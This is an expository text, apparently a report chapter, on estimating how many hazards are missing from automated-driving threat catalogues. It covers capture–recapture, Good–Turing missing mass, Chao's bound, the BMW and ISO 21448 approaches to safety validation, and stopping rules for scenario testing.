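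Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes with FSD uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA lists no owner complaints for the investigation, so these did not make up for any missing reports. The reporting rules also cover only crashes, so there may be no public record when a car fails to detect a pedestrian who jumps back in time.

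People outside the agency see even less. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three further deaths and describe how redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn from them. An engineer at another carmaker couldn't work out what to test from a record that showed only that somebody died. To add an entry, she would need to know about the light, the weather and what the system detected.

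Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust. Nine crashes would mean one every 1.1 million miles if it had driven 10 million miles in those conditions, but one every 1.1 billion if it had driven 10 billion. Tesla has said that its whole fleet covers half a million miles every three and a half minutes, or about 200 million a day, but this includes driving by people in clear weather. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but even those figures would not show how many miles were driven in glare.

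Finally, investigators infer causes after the event. They selected the nine Tesla crashes because visibility was poor, so it was bound to be a common factor. To find out how much poor visibility raised the risk, they would need to compare these drives with others in equally poor visibility that ended safely. Tesla's estimate that its update might have affected three crashes is also counterfactual, and Tesla is the company under investigation. In the Waymo flood recall, the field for the cause is blank.

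The cause of a crash may be uncertain at first. According to Digital Trends, a Tesla on a Californian freeway drove through cones and flares into a parked police car on 13 October 2026, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, or that the flares or flashing lights had confused the cameras. A catalogue entry for "flares at a closed road" based on this crash would therefore be a conjecture, and would need the same tests as an entry that an expert had written at a desk.

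## Estimating how many entries are missing

When two teams search the same system separately, the less their lists overlap, the more threats probably remain to be found. Engineers can use the overlap to estimate how many threats both teams missed. With a long enough record of observations, they can also estimate the chance that the next threat will be one nobody has listed. Both estimates rest on assumptions that threats on a road often violate.

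### Two teams and one system

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them, and checking how many animals in a later catch carry a mark. The method is called *capture–recapture*, and it works for lists too. Suppose a system has N hazards. One team finds N₁ of them, another finds N₂, and N₁₂ appear on both lists. If the second team is as likely to find a hazard that the first team found as one that it missed, it will find the same share of the first team's list as of all hazards:

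N₁₂ / N₁ = N₂ / N, and therefore N = N₁ · N₂ / N₁₂

Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification* (2006), applied the formula to the hazard logs of two companies competing for a British defence contract. Both were analysing equipment for a land vehicle, with the same user requirements and safety standard. They used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects. Independent safety auditors matched the entries in the two logs halfway through the assessment phase and again at its end. The customer later dropped some optional features, so the table gives the halfway figures with and without them.

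| | Halfway | Halfway, without dropped features | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed by company 1 | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards listed by company 2 | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 84 | 68 | 47 |
| Share found by company 1 | 55% | 67% | 85% |
| Share found by company 2 | 48% | 49% | 88% |

The two companies together had apparently missed about 20 hazards halfway through, or 12 without the dropped features, and about one by the end. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the analysis had matured. But the number of different hazards also fell, from 56 to 46, which is odd if the search was making progress. A different auditor did each comparison, without seeing the other's results, so part of the rise in shared hazards from 22 to 35 may have come from the second auditor matching hazards more generously.

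The estimate is sensitive to such judgements. If the second auditor had accepted 25 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 66 hazards, with ten missing from both lists instead of one.

### What hazard teams miss

Some omissions look obvious in hindsight. One company left out excessive vibration, and the other left out inadequate ventilation. Both teams had experienced safety engineers and spent 344 and 350 hours on three tasks related to hazard identification, so lack of experience or effort does not explain the gaps. The companies' different designs explain some of the differences, but the customer told the winning company about some hazards it might have overlooked.

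The teams also disagreed about the severity of hazards that both had found. At the end, they gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but for two others one team chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Most of the large differences had a reasonable explanation, such as a more toxic material in one of the designs.

Caseley and colleagues also report older experiments by Suokas at the Technical Research Centre of Finland, which compared several methods of identifying hazards in industry. HAZOP found 89 per cent of the hazards that were identified in the experiment and that it is meant to find, a measure Suokas called *coverage*. It found 71 per cent of the hazards in accident reports, a measure called *validity*. In one experiment, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. In another, the analysts missed more than 40 per cent of the hazards of one subsystem.

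Validity is closer to what a carmaker needs to know, because it is measured by comparing the list with real events. But a new system has no accident reports, and even an old one may have hazards that have not yet caused an accident. Suokas's figures also come from industrial systems, and those for a perception network could be quite different.

Rushton, Gowers and colleagues explain in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* how a team can complete its HAZOP grid and still miss hazards. The guide words cover possible deviations thoroughly, but the team may fail to think of a cause or consequence of a deviation. The team often gets another chance, since the same chain of events can come up under several guide words. However, the repetition makes meetings tedious, and bored analysts suggest fewer causes.

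Their survey of ten offshore operators also found that some companies recorded only the items that called for action, others recorded every hazard, and others made an entry for every guide word. These differences make lists hard to compare. If one team leaves out hazards that the design already deals with and another includes them, the overlap shrinks and the formula's estimate of missing hazards includes some that both teams had considered.

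### When the overlap misleads

The formula assumes that the teams' finds are independent, but teams with the same training and the same checklists tend to think of the same threats. Suppose there are 100 threats, of which 50 are easy to think of, such as fog, and 50 are hard. Each team finds 90 per cent of the easy threats and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Each list has 50 entries, and 41 entries are on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 50 × 50 / 41 = 61 threats in total. The teams have found 59 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed two. They have actually missed 41.

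If both teams have the same chance of finding any given threat, but that chance varies from threat to threat, the formula gives roughly

N / (1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of these chances divided by their mean. In the example, c is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and 100 / 1.64 is 61. The estimate is right only if every threat is equally easy to find, and otherwise it is too low. The two defence companies ended with 46 hazards found and 47 estimated. Those numbers fit a nearly complete list, but they would also fit two teams that had found the easy hazards and few of the hard ones.

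Teams with different specialities cause the opposite error. Suppose 50 of the 100 threats concern sensors and 50 concern what people do in the street. A team of sensor engineers finds 80 per cent of the sensor threats and 20 per cent of the street threats, and a team of driving experts does the reverse. Each team again lists 50 threats, but only 16 are on both lists, so the formula gives 156.

These two teams have found 84 threats, compared with 59 for the similar teams. But by the formula, the similar teams' combined list is 97 per cent complete and these teams' list is 54 per cent complete, so a manager who chose between the pairs by completeness score would choose the pair that found fewer threats.

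A language model can serve as one of the two searchers. In the earlier invented example, engineers found 60 of 100 conditions and a model found 40. If the searches were independent, they would share 24 conditions, and the estimate would be 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. In practice, a model trained on published engineering texts will probably propose many of the threats that engineers already know, so the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. If the engineers have read the model's list first, the overlap is almost useless for estimating the total.

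The formula also cannot account for threats that neither team could find. If nobody on either team knows that pulses from another car's lidar can disturb a sensor, that threat does not affect the overlap.

Even careful auditors can disagree about which entries match. One of the defence companies listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications, while the other wrote "human error". Suppose each company also listed 20 other hazards, ten of which are on both lists. The table shows three ways of handling this mismatch in detail.

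| Treatment | List 1 | List 2 | On both | Estimated total | Share found by both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the three hazards into one | 21 | 21 | 11 | 40 | 77% |
| Leave all four unmatched | 23 | 21 | 10 | 48 | 70% |
| Split "human error" into three | 23 | 23 | 13 | 41 | 81% |

The teams know the same things in every row. Anyone who used CV-HAZOP and Zhu's catalogue of driving conditions as the two lists would face this choice repeatedly. For example, CV-HAZOP's single entry for more particles than expected would match four separate entries in Zhu's catalogue (fog, heavy snow, light snow and exhaust fumes).

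### Kinds that turn up only once

A fleet that records every threat it meets can do without a second team. Let n be the number of observations, f₁ the number of kinds of threat observed exactly once, and f₂ the number observed exactly twice. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass, the probability that the next observation will be of an unlisted kind, is

f₁ / n

You can see why by taking one observation out of the record and treating it as the next to arrive. It will look new only if no other observation in the record is of the same kind. If you do this with each of the n observations in turn, the one you remove will look new f₁ times, once for each kind that was recorded only once. For example, if a fleet has recorded 1,000 threats and 20 kinds occurred only once, the chance that the next threat is of a new kind is about 2 per cent. Encounter completeness refers to this chance. Koopman's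 surprise rate tracks how often developers have met something new, while the Good–Turing estimate uses the rare kinds in the whole record to estimate how likely the next observation is to be new.

According to Böhme's *STADS* (2018), Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Ecologists use it to estimate how many of a forest's insects belong to species they have not yet caught. Böhme applied it to software testing, where kinds of program behaviour take the place of species.

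It is harder to estimate how many kinds are missing. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound for the total:

S + f₁² / (2 · f₂)

where S is the number of kinds observed so far. Suppose all kinds are equally common and each is expected to occur λ times in the record. The chances of seeing a kind zero, one or two times are then about e^(−λ), λ·e^(−λ) and λ²·e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the middle term and dividing by twice the last gives the first, so f₁² / (2 · f₂) estimates the number of kinds with no observations. If some kinds are more common than others, the true number is at least this large on average. For a fleet that has recorded 200 kinds, 20 of them once and 10 of them twice, the bound is 220.

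The bound can be far too low. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times, with six different meanings. Three of the meanings occurred once and two occurred twice. The researchers set the true missing mass at 21 per cent, divided equally among 21 unseen meanings. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 3/15, or 20 per cent, which is very close. Chao's formula estimates only 9/4, or 2.25, unseen meanings instead of 21.

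A safety team can therefore trust an estimate of the missing mass more than an estimate of the number of missing entries, though neither is very reliable in a small sample. If only two meanings, not three, had been seen once, the Good–Turing estimate would have fallen from 20 to 13 per cent. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 50 per cent when much of the evidence comes from kinds seen once. In their example it changes 20 per cent to 20.4 per cent. In 360 experiments, the correction helped most with small samples that had many rare kinds. For missing mass on artificial data, it performed about as well overall as the plain estimate.

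Böhme tested the ecologists' formulas by running an automatic testing tool on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates generally improved as the tool ran longer, but they could not predict sudden discoveries. Ten minutes into one run, the formula predicted that the tool would have reached 71.7 per cent of the program's statements after 15 minutes. The tool actually reached 83.3 per cent, because it changes its search in response to what it finds. A carmaker also changes its search when it sends its cars back to a junction where they met a new threat, so its estimates can go wrong for the same reason.

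Böhme also stresses that such estimates hold only for what the search can reach, just as an ecologist cannot use a coarse net to estimate the number of insects small enough to pass through it. Data from a fleet that does not drive in heavy snow cannot be used to estimate how many threats heavy snow would bring.

### The workshop conditions as an example

Zhu's four workshops allow a rough calculation. Their session totals add up to 162 identifications, including 43 from the exercise without a driving scene. After merging duplicates, she reports 122 different conditions, 15 of which came up in more than one scene. Her catalogue does not list how often each condition came up, so these totals give only a range for f₁.

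There were 162 − 122 = 40 repeats. If they all concerned the 15 shared conditions, the other 107 conditions came up once, and the estimated missing mass is 107/162, or 66 per cent. If each repeat concerned a different condition, 40 conditions came up twice and 82 came up once, which gives 82/162, or 51 per cent. The version of the estimate that Böhme gives for data in which a scene can contain several conditions leads to the same division. The next condition named by a similar group would therefore have between a one-half and a two-thirds chance of being new.

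Chao's bound varies much more. If 82 conditions came up once and 40 twice, at least 82²/80 = 84 are missing, for a total of 206. If only the 15 shared conditions recurred, then given the totals, at most 12 of them can have come up exactly twice. In that case at least 107²/24 = 477 are missing, for a total of about 600.

Ecologists also have a formula for the number of new kinds to expect from m further observations:

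f₀ · [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n · f₀ + f₁))^m]

where f₀ is the estimated number of missing kinds. With m = n = 162, it gives 52 new conditions in the first case and 96 in the second. Holding another four workshops would thus have added somewhere between 50 and 100 conditions to the catalogue.

These figures come from workshops rather than roads, and Zhu deliberately chose busy scenes. A random sample of driving would contain more quiet stretches and repeat ordinary conditions more often, which would lower the missing mass. But it would also include scenes that her criteria excluded, such as an empty, unlit country road, which may have threats of their own. The estimate for random driving could therefore be higher or lower.

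The experts also named conditions they could imagine, whether or not a car had encountered them. An animal suddenly crossing the road counts as one entry, however often it happens. People in meetings also avoid repeating what a colleague has just said, and the procedure changed between workshops. The figures do support the conclusion that ten scenes were far too few to exhaust these experts' ideas.

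The Good–Turing estimate requires a count of every occurrence, so some other counts are unsuitable for it. For example, at least 51 of the 101 outlines that experts drew in KITTI marked a condition with no other outline, which would give a missing mass of at least 50 per cent. But the experts only had to mark each condition once, so a condition with one outline may have been common in the images.

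### How finely to cut the list

The figure of 122 conditions depends on what counts as a separate condition. The catalogue in the appendix of Zhu's thesis has 146 rows. Her chart shows nine atmospheric conditions, but the catalogue lists 18, with separate rows for heavy rain, light rain and "adverse" weather. If all 146 rows count as different conditions, the 162 identifications contain only 16 repeats, and about 130 conditions came up once. If each of Zhu's eight broad clusters counts as one condition, all eight recurred from scene to scene.

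| What counts as one kind | Number of kinds | Kinds seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Condition, as counted in the text | 122 | 82–107 | 51–66% |
| Row in the catalogue | 146 | about 130 | about 80% |

The same four workshops look complete or very incomplete depending on how broadly an entry is defined. An estimate of zero missing clusters means that the next condition found will probably fit an existing cluster, such as occlusion or ambiguous traffic guidance, but a test engineer still doesn't know which specific conditions to recreate on the road.

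A team should therefore decide how broad each entry is before estimating how many are missing. One sensible rule is to group two conditions if a network that handles one can be expected to handle the other. Light and dense fog could share an entry if tests show that the network handles both in the same way. Spray from lorries would need its own entry if the training data contain hardly any examples of it.

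Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the missing mass to kinds that a dataset contains but only rarely. They call a kind a state and define the blind-spot mass as

B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all states x with N(x) < τ

where P(x) is the probability of meeting state x in use, N(x) is the number of examples in the data, and τ is the number of examples a team considers sufficient. With τ = 1, this is the ordinary missing mass. A higher τ suits a catalogue well, because an entry with one recorded example is known but has hardly been tested.

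Their data came from wearable motion sensors and hospital admissions, not from driving. In one set of 1,533 recordings, they first distinguished 14 activities. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44 states, and then adding movement intensity gave 78. The blind-spot mass grew with each step, although the recordings stayed the same.

With finer states for another set of motion data, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. The hospital data gave the same figure, which Pal and colleagues take as a sign that the problem is general. The match is weak evidence for this, because the hospital data covered only 275 admissions, sorted by a four-digit diagnosis code, and broader codes would have given a lower figure. Here, 95 per cent means that all but about 14 admissions had a code that occurred fewer than five times.

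The calculation also uses each state's observed share of the data as its probability. States that never occurred in the data therefore get a probability of zero, and the reported figures leave them out. With τ = 1, the method would give a blind-spot mass of zero for any dataset. A team that wants to include unlisted threats has to use the Good–Turing estimate for them.

The definition is still useful for interpreting test results:

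overall accuracy = (1 − B) · accuracy on well-covered states + B · accuracy on the rest

If 10 per cent of encounters involve thinly covered states, a network that is right 70 per cent of the time in those states and 99 per cent of the time in the others has an overall accuracy of 96.1 per cent. No one could tell from that figure alone that the errors are concentrated in the thinly covered states.

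Pal and colleagues also suggest weighting each state by the harm an error could cause. This would answer the objection that encounter completeness treats a fatal threat the same as one that causes a slight jolt. A team could weight entries with few examples this way, but not threats that nobody has thought of.

### The price of rare conditions

The formula for the number of rain recordings also gives the number of independent observations a team needs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a condition with probability p at least once:

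n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a condition with a probability of one in a million, that is about three million observations.

Collecting these scenes takes a long time because they must be independent, and a thousand frames of the same junction are closer to one observation than to a thousand. If a car comes to a sufficiently different scene every ten minutes, three million scenes take 500,000 hours, or 500 days for a fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day. If the people or programs that review the recordings detect the condition only half the time, the fleet needs twice as long.

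That effort gives only a 95 per cent chance of seeing the condition once, and testing the network in it takes many more sightings. The earlier calculation for rain required 667 recordings. To collect that many of a one-in-a-million condition, a fleet would need about 667 million observations on average. Staging the condition on a test track or simulating it is much cheaper, but somebody has to identify the condition first.

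By the same formula, 10,000 independent observations without a new kind of threat are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a missing mass of 3 in 10,000.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use similar reasoning to decide when a carmaker can stop collecting data. They treat it as a *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many packets of football stickers one has to buy to complete the album. Their method has four steps:

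1. Sort recorded driving into scenario types, such as lane changes and emergency braking, and calculate how common each type is.
2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, with a small probability chosen by the team.
3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared at least once, and repeat this many times to find how many draws are enough in 95 or 99 per cent of the runs.
4. Stop collecting if the real data already contain more scenarios than this and the imaginary type has not turned up.

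For a hypothetical type with a probability of one in 10,000, the simulation required about 30,000 scenarios for 95 per cent confidence and 46,000 for 99 per cent. Whether the team already knew 15 types or 45 made almost no difference, because the number of scenarios required depends mainly on the probability of the rarest type. The formula 3/p, where p is that probability, gives the 95 per cent figure without any simulation.

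One of the four distributions they tried needed 48,000 scenarios at 95 per cent, because 15 of its known types were nearly as rare as the imaginary one and the simulation ran until those appeared too. Including the known types seems unnecessary, since the team has already found them.

The confidence level applies to a single hidden type. Suppose there are 100 hidden types, each with a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in a given scenario. After 46,000 scenarios, each type has about a 1 per cent chance of not having appeared, so the team should expect to have missed one of them.

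Types rarer than the chosen limit can also add up. Ten thousand types with a probability of one in a million each would together make up 1 per cent of all scenarios. The Good–Turing estimate would give some warning of this, because new types would keep turning up once each. A team should therefore calculate it alongside the stopping rule.

A complete list of scenario types can still omit threats. "Emergency braking" counts as one type whether the car brakes in clear weather, in smoke or in front of low sun. A finer division would separate these cases but require far more data. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting method affects the number of types, that suitable probabilities for the imaginary type are hard to choose, and that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Three of their four distributions are invented, so the results illustrate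 the rule but do not measure how complete any real dataset is.

### A changing world and an attacker

All these estimates assume that the probability of encountering each threat stays the same. A fleet that drives only from April to September may find almost nothing new in its last month, and the Good–Turing estimate may fall close to zero. That estimate is reasonable for summer, but it doesn't account for winter threats such as snow-covered road signs.

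The system also has to stay the same. In the defence project, leaving out the abandoned features lowered the estimated total from 84 hazards to 68, although neither team had searched any better. For a car, a software update changes little if the team lists everything unusual on the road. But if the team lists only conditions that made its own network err, retraining can change all the probabilities at once, and earlier observations may no longer be relevant.

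Teams can calculate a separate estimate for each season, city and software version. This makes it more plausible to assume that conditions are stable, but each sample is smaller, so a few kinds of threat seen only once can change the estimate considerably.

No such division helps against an attacker who has read the catalogue, because the Good–Turing estimate treats the next threat as a random draw. An attacker who deliberately avoids the list will use an unlisted threat every time, even if only one natural encounter in a million involves one. A city's record also contains no trace of an attack, such as taping a pattern to a stop sign, until someone first carries it out there.

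Attacks can also distort the estimate for natural threats. If a prank becomes popular and forty altered signs appear in one week, the observations are not independent, because the signs all copy one idea. A team should keep them out of the record it uses for weather and traffic.

A carmaker can still use capture–recapture by hiring two groups of specialists to attack its perception network. If each group finds 30 attacks and 20 are the same, they have found 40 different attacks. The formula estimates a total of 45, so five are missing. The estimate covers only what people with similar skills and tools could find at the time, and a newly published technique can make it obsolete. A large number of missing attacks is a good reason to hire a third group, but even a small number can leave the network vulnerable because an attacker needs only one.

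## What a safety case can claim from an incomplete catalogue

A safety case, the written argument that a vehicle is safe enough to release, cannot claim that its threat catalogue is complete, because nobody could prove it. Engineers instead claim that their evidence is sufficient, which usually means that the residual risk is below a stated limit and that the evidence covers the operational design domain (ODD). Each claim is weak without the other. A car driven only in summer may have a very low accident rate, but that is little evidence of how safe it is in January. Driving once in every kind of weather would cover the ODD but provide too little data to estimate how often the car fails.

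### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448 asks developers to set an *acceptance criterion*, a limit on the residual risk from hazardous behaviour. They then choose a *validation target*, such as a distance to drive without an incident, that would show the car meets this limit. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the tests must also sufficiently cover the relevant scenarios, including hazardous ones nobody has identified yet.

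Developers can justify the limit in several ways. For example, they can compare the car with similar systems already in use, or require a *positive risk balance*, meaning that the car reduces risk overall compared with human drivers. For automatic emergency braking, the standard gives an example of the distance to drive without an incident:

distance = −ln(α) / A

where A is the highest acceptable rate of incidents and α is the chance that a car exactly at this limit passes by luck. ISO does not prescribe a value for α. Its example accepts a chance of about one in three, and reducing this to one in a hundred makes the distance more than four times as long.

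UL 4600 prescribes neither a method for compiling the hazard log nor a complete list of topics, so a developer has to argue in the safety case why its own list is long enough.

In the EU, fully automated vehicles need approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). According to In Compliance Magazine, the regulation's annexes cover the information a manufacturer must supply, the performance required in various scenarios, and the review process. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), discussing the draft rules in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, saw one of the main challenges as proving that the residual risk is lower than it would be without the system. A safety case could not prove this from a list of threats alone, even a perfect one.

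Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment in March 2026 removed limits on the number of vehicles that can be approved, opening the way to series production of automated valet parking. Threats missing from a catalogue matter more in a larger fleet. A threat that injures somebody once in ten million hours of driving would injure somebody about every three years in a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day, but every ten days in a fleet of 100,000.

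### How BMW argued for its traffic-jam system

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The driver may look away from the road but must take over when asked. The paper's examples are meant to explain the method, so their figures are not BMW's actual risk estimates.

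The framework requires a positive risk balance. In the example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours of such traffic, so the car must stay below 1.5 such injuries in ten million hours by a safety margin.

Werling and colleagues know of no method guaranteed to find every hazardous scenario. They make the search manageable by ignoring causes at first. For example, rain makes a late reaction more likely, but they start by asking only what happens if the car fails to brake for an obstacle. The resulting safety requirement also applies when the cause is a threat that nobody has listed.

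The team then has three options for each scenario. It can accept the risk, as it does in the example for a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead, where the estimated rate is less than one severe injury in a billion hours. It can change the product, for instance by leaving out automatic lane changes. Otherwise, it must design the car to handle the scenario.

The worked example for the last option is a vehicle that has stopped partly in the car's lane. The car meets one every 50 hours, and a tenth of collisions would be fatal. To cause at most one death in a billion hours, the car can fail in no more than one in two million encounters. Demonstrating this directly would take about two million test-track runs without a failure.

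BMW's solution is to use separate camera, lidar and radar channels and to brake when at least two of them detect the obstacle. Suppose the three channels miss it 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 trials. The framework estimates each probability of failure as (misses + 1) / (trials + 2), so that a perfect record does not count as proof of perfection. If the channels fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is

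p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 91,000. To support the same figure by testing only the complete system, the team would need about a hundred times as many trials. Even so, the result is about 22 times the failure rate that the budget allows.

In a simulation that also accounts for late detections and crash severity, the risk from this scenario alone is more than seven times the limit for the whole system. The team traces most of this risk to the car's speed and therefore limits how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

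The reduction in testing depends on the channels failing independently. Suppose an unlisted condition occurs in one encounter in 10,000 and blinds two of the channels. Joint failures would be about ten times as frequent, yet 1,000 representative trials would have a 90 per cent chance of not including the condition. Werling and colleagues give a related example, in which radar and lidar both have difficulty separating a stationary object from the background.

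### What the list contributes to the statistics

BMW's framework uses listed conditions to decide what to vary in experiments. Experts name the factors that could affect a result, such as the distance at which a sensor detects a stopped vehicle. In one example, the factors are the stopped vehicle's sideways offset and angle, the automated car's speed, and rain.

Werling and colleagues generated data from a formula in which the vehicle's angle has no effect at low speed. An experiment of 100 runs that changed one factor at a time showed an effect only for offset and speed, because it changed the angle only at low speed. Testing all 16 combinations in 96 runs also showed an effect for angle. A team would therefore have been wrong to delete "vehicle at an angle" from its catalogue after the first experiment.

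An unlisted condition can still affect the risk estimate if it occurred during the trials. In one example, the listed factors explain about half the variation in detection distance, and the simulation keeps the rest as random noise, which includes the effects of any unlisted conditions in the trials. Trials on a test track in June would not include freezing fog, so if the list also omitted it, the estimate would not account for it.

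### Ways to reduce test driving

By ISO's formula, a team would need 20 million hours without a severe injury to support BMW's example limit with 95 per cent confidence. That is 55 years for 100 cars driving ten hours a day. Betschinske and colleagues at TU Darmstadt, with funding from the car parts supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways to reduce such driving. They assessed each by four criteria:

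- whether the saving can be quantified
- what could make the result invalid
- which steps are still missing before anyone can apply it
- whether it works without knowledge of the system's internals

| Approach | How it saves driving | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Break down the limit on harm | Allows for errors that hurt nobody | The probabilities involved may depend on each other |
| Break down the hazardous behaviour | Measures a frequent trigger and the car's response separately | Results from an older system may not apply to the new one |
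| Use redundancy | Tests each channel separately | Channels may share weaknesses |
| Lower the required confidence | Accepts a greater role for luck | Hard to justify |
| Sequential testing | Evaluates results continuously, so one incident need not restart the test | Its guarantees depend on strict starting assumptions |
| Bayesian statistics | Adds knowledge from earlier systems | No standard way to turn that knowledge into numbers |
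| High-yield routes | Favours roads where trouble is likely | No established way to correct for the choice of roads |
| Extreme value analysis | Estimates the rate of rare failures from near misses | Depends on how the team measures a near miss |
| Virtual field test | Converts old recordings to what a new sensor would see | No published validation |
| Scenario-based testing | Stages or simulates selected scenarios | No accepted threshold for coverage |

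The reviewers found that every approach had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace field testing. Redundancy, sequential testing and breaking down the limit on harm had no major missing steps, but they lacked guidance and practical examples. The reviewers note that these ratings are their own opinions.

They also found hardly any detailed implementations in the literature. BMW's framework, published two months before the date on their manuscript, comes close to being a detailed implementation, although its numbers are illustrative. It combines several of these approaches but still relies on data from customers' cars and a development fleet. Road driving remains useful because it exposes a car to conditions nobody selected.

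### When to stop testing scenarios

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that scenario-based testing has no sound rule for when to stop. A team can test every scenario on its list and still not know the probability of a crash in the next scenario its car encounters. Coverage also depends on arbitrary choices, such as whether to divide speeds into steps of 5 or 20 km/h.

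The researchers propose estimating the probability of failure per scenario:

θ = sum of θᵢ · wᵢ over all scenario types i

where θᵢ is the probability of failure in type i and wᵢ is the share of that type in real driving. The stopping rule would then depend on the residual risk that assessors are willing to accept.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that selected scenarios don't always improve safety more than ordinary driving. The table compares 100 tests of each of 100 scenario types with 10,000 scenarios drawn at random from real driving, for a weakness that affects only one type.

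| Share of driving in this type | Failure rate within the type | Chance of missing it with selected tests | Chance of missing it with random driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.003% | 37% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 61% | 0.005% |

Selected tests are much better at finding the first weakness but much worse at finding the second, which causes ten times as many failures on the road.

This comparison assumes that both methods run the same number of tests. Simulated scenarios are inexpensive, and running 1,000 per type reduces the chance of missing the second weakness to 0.7 per cent, provided the simulator reproduces that weakness. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing failure rates in simulation and on the road. Their example has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones. The simulator fails the check because the calculated probability that the two estimates agree to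 within two percentage points is 83 per cent, below the required 95. They concede that a small road sample may contain no failures. A simulator without realistic glare could then pass the check because the road sample contained no glare either.

De Gelder and Op den Camp had already offered a partial answer to the stopping problem. For each scenario type, they multiply its frequency in recorded driving by the probability of a crash in simulation. They also calculate how much of the uncertainty comes from limited recordings and how much from limited simulations. A developer can use this to decide whether to add recordings or simulations, and can stop when the upper bound on the risk is below the limit. Betschinske and colleagues expect scenario-based testing to shape future safety validation, but they could not find specific coverage thresholds in the literature, which supports Zhao's complaint.

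De Gelder and Op den Camp assume that the list contains every relevant scenario type. If a type is missing, its risk is left out of the total.

### Allowing for what is not on the list

A safety case can include a separate term for missing scenario types:

total risk = risk in listed scenarios + rate of unlisted scenarios × chance that one causes severe harm

Missing-mass estimators can supply the rate. Suppose a car meets a new scenario every ten minutes, and one unlisted scenario in 1,000 ends in a severe injury. Even if BMW's whole example limit were allotted to unlisted scenarios, they could make up no more than one scenario in 40,000. To support this with 95 per cent confidence, a team would need to observe 120,000 independent scenarios without finding a new type. That takes 20,000 hours of driving, or 20 days for the fleet that would need 55 years to demonstrate the limit directly.

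The reduction to 20 days comes from the figure of one in 1,000, the share of unseen scenarios that cause a severe injury. If the share were one in ten, the 20 days would become more than five years. Tests of listed scenarios cannot establish this share, but a developer can try to lower it with measures that protect people even when the threat is unknown.

### Measures that do not need a list

| Measure | What it adds | What it still assumes |
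|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the ODD | It removes whole groups of threats, such as everything that comes with rain. | The car notices in time that it is leaving the ODD. |
| Detecting unfamiliar input while driving | The car can slow down or hand over when its data look unlike the training data. | Dangerous inputs look unfamiliar to the detector. |
| Using sensors that fail differently | One sensor can detect what another misses. | No unlisted condition degrades several sensors at once. |
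| Monitoring after release | The maker can discover new threats and restrict the cars. | Problems leave a record, and the maker acts before they cause serious harm. |

BMW's example product is not allowed to drive in rain or through roadworks, and if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, it stops in its lane. Low speed also reduces the harm from threats that nobody has listed, since a car at 60 kilometres an hour has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 120. But a narrower ODD can make the safety target stricter, because the car has to beat the record of human drivers, who may have fewer accidents in the remaining conditions.

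A detector for unfamiliar input needs its own testing. The detector trained only on normal images missed two of the three simulated camera attacks. Such a detector may also fail when an unusual object looks like something common, as the moon can look like an amber traffic light.

Different sensors do not solve the whole problem either, because spray and fog can degrade cameras and lidar together. A single condition can also impair both a system and its backup. Werling and colleagues describe a car that detects a steering problem and brakes to a stop. If ice caused the problem, it also lengthens the braking distance.

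Werling and colleagues suggest having a round-the-clock team monitor the fleet and examine every emergency stop the cars make automatically. If stops cluster on one stretch of road, the company can switch the system off there. Werling and colleagues report that the BMW system is performing as expected in use, but give no figures. Monitoring based on emergency stops would miss cases in which the car failed to detect a problem, as the Tesla visibility investigation illustrates.

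### Checklists and box-ticking

One argument for catalogues is that they preserve experience when engineers leave or change jobs. Werling and colleagues make a similar point about software faults. Developers have no widely accepted way to measure software reliability statistically, so they rely on procedures that worked in past projects and are now part of standards.

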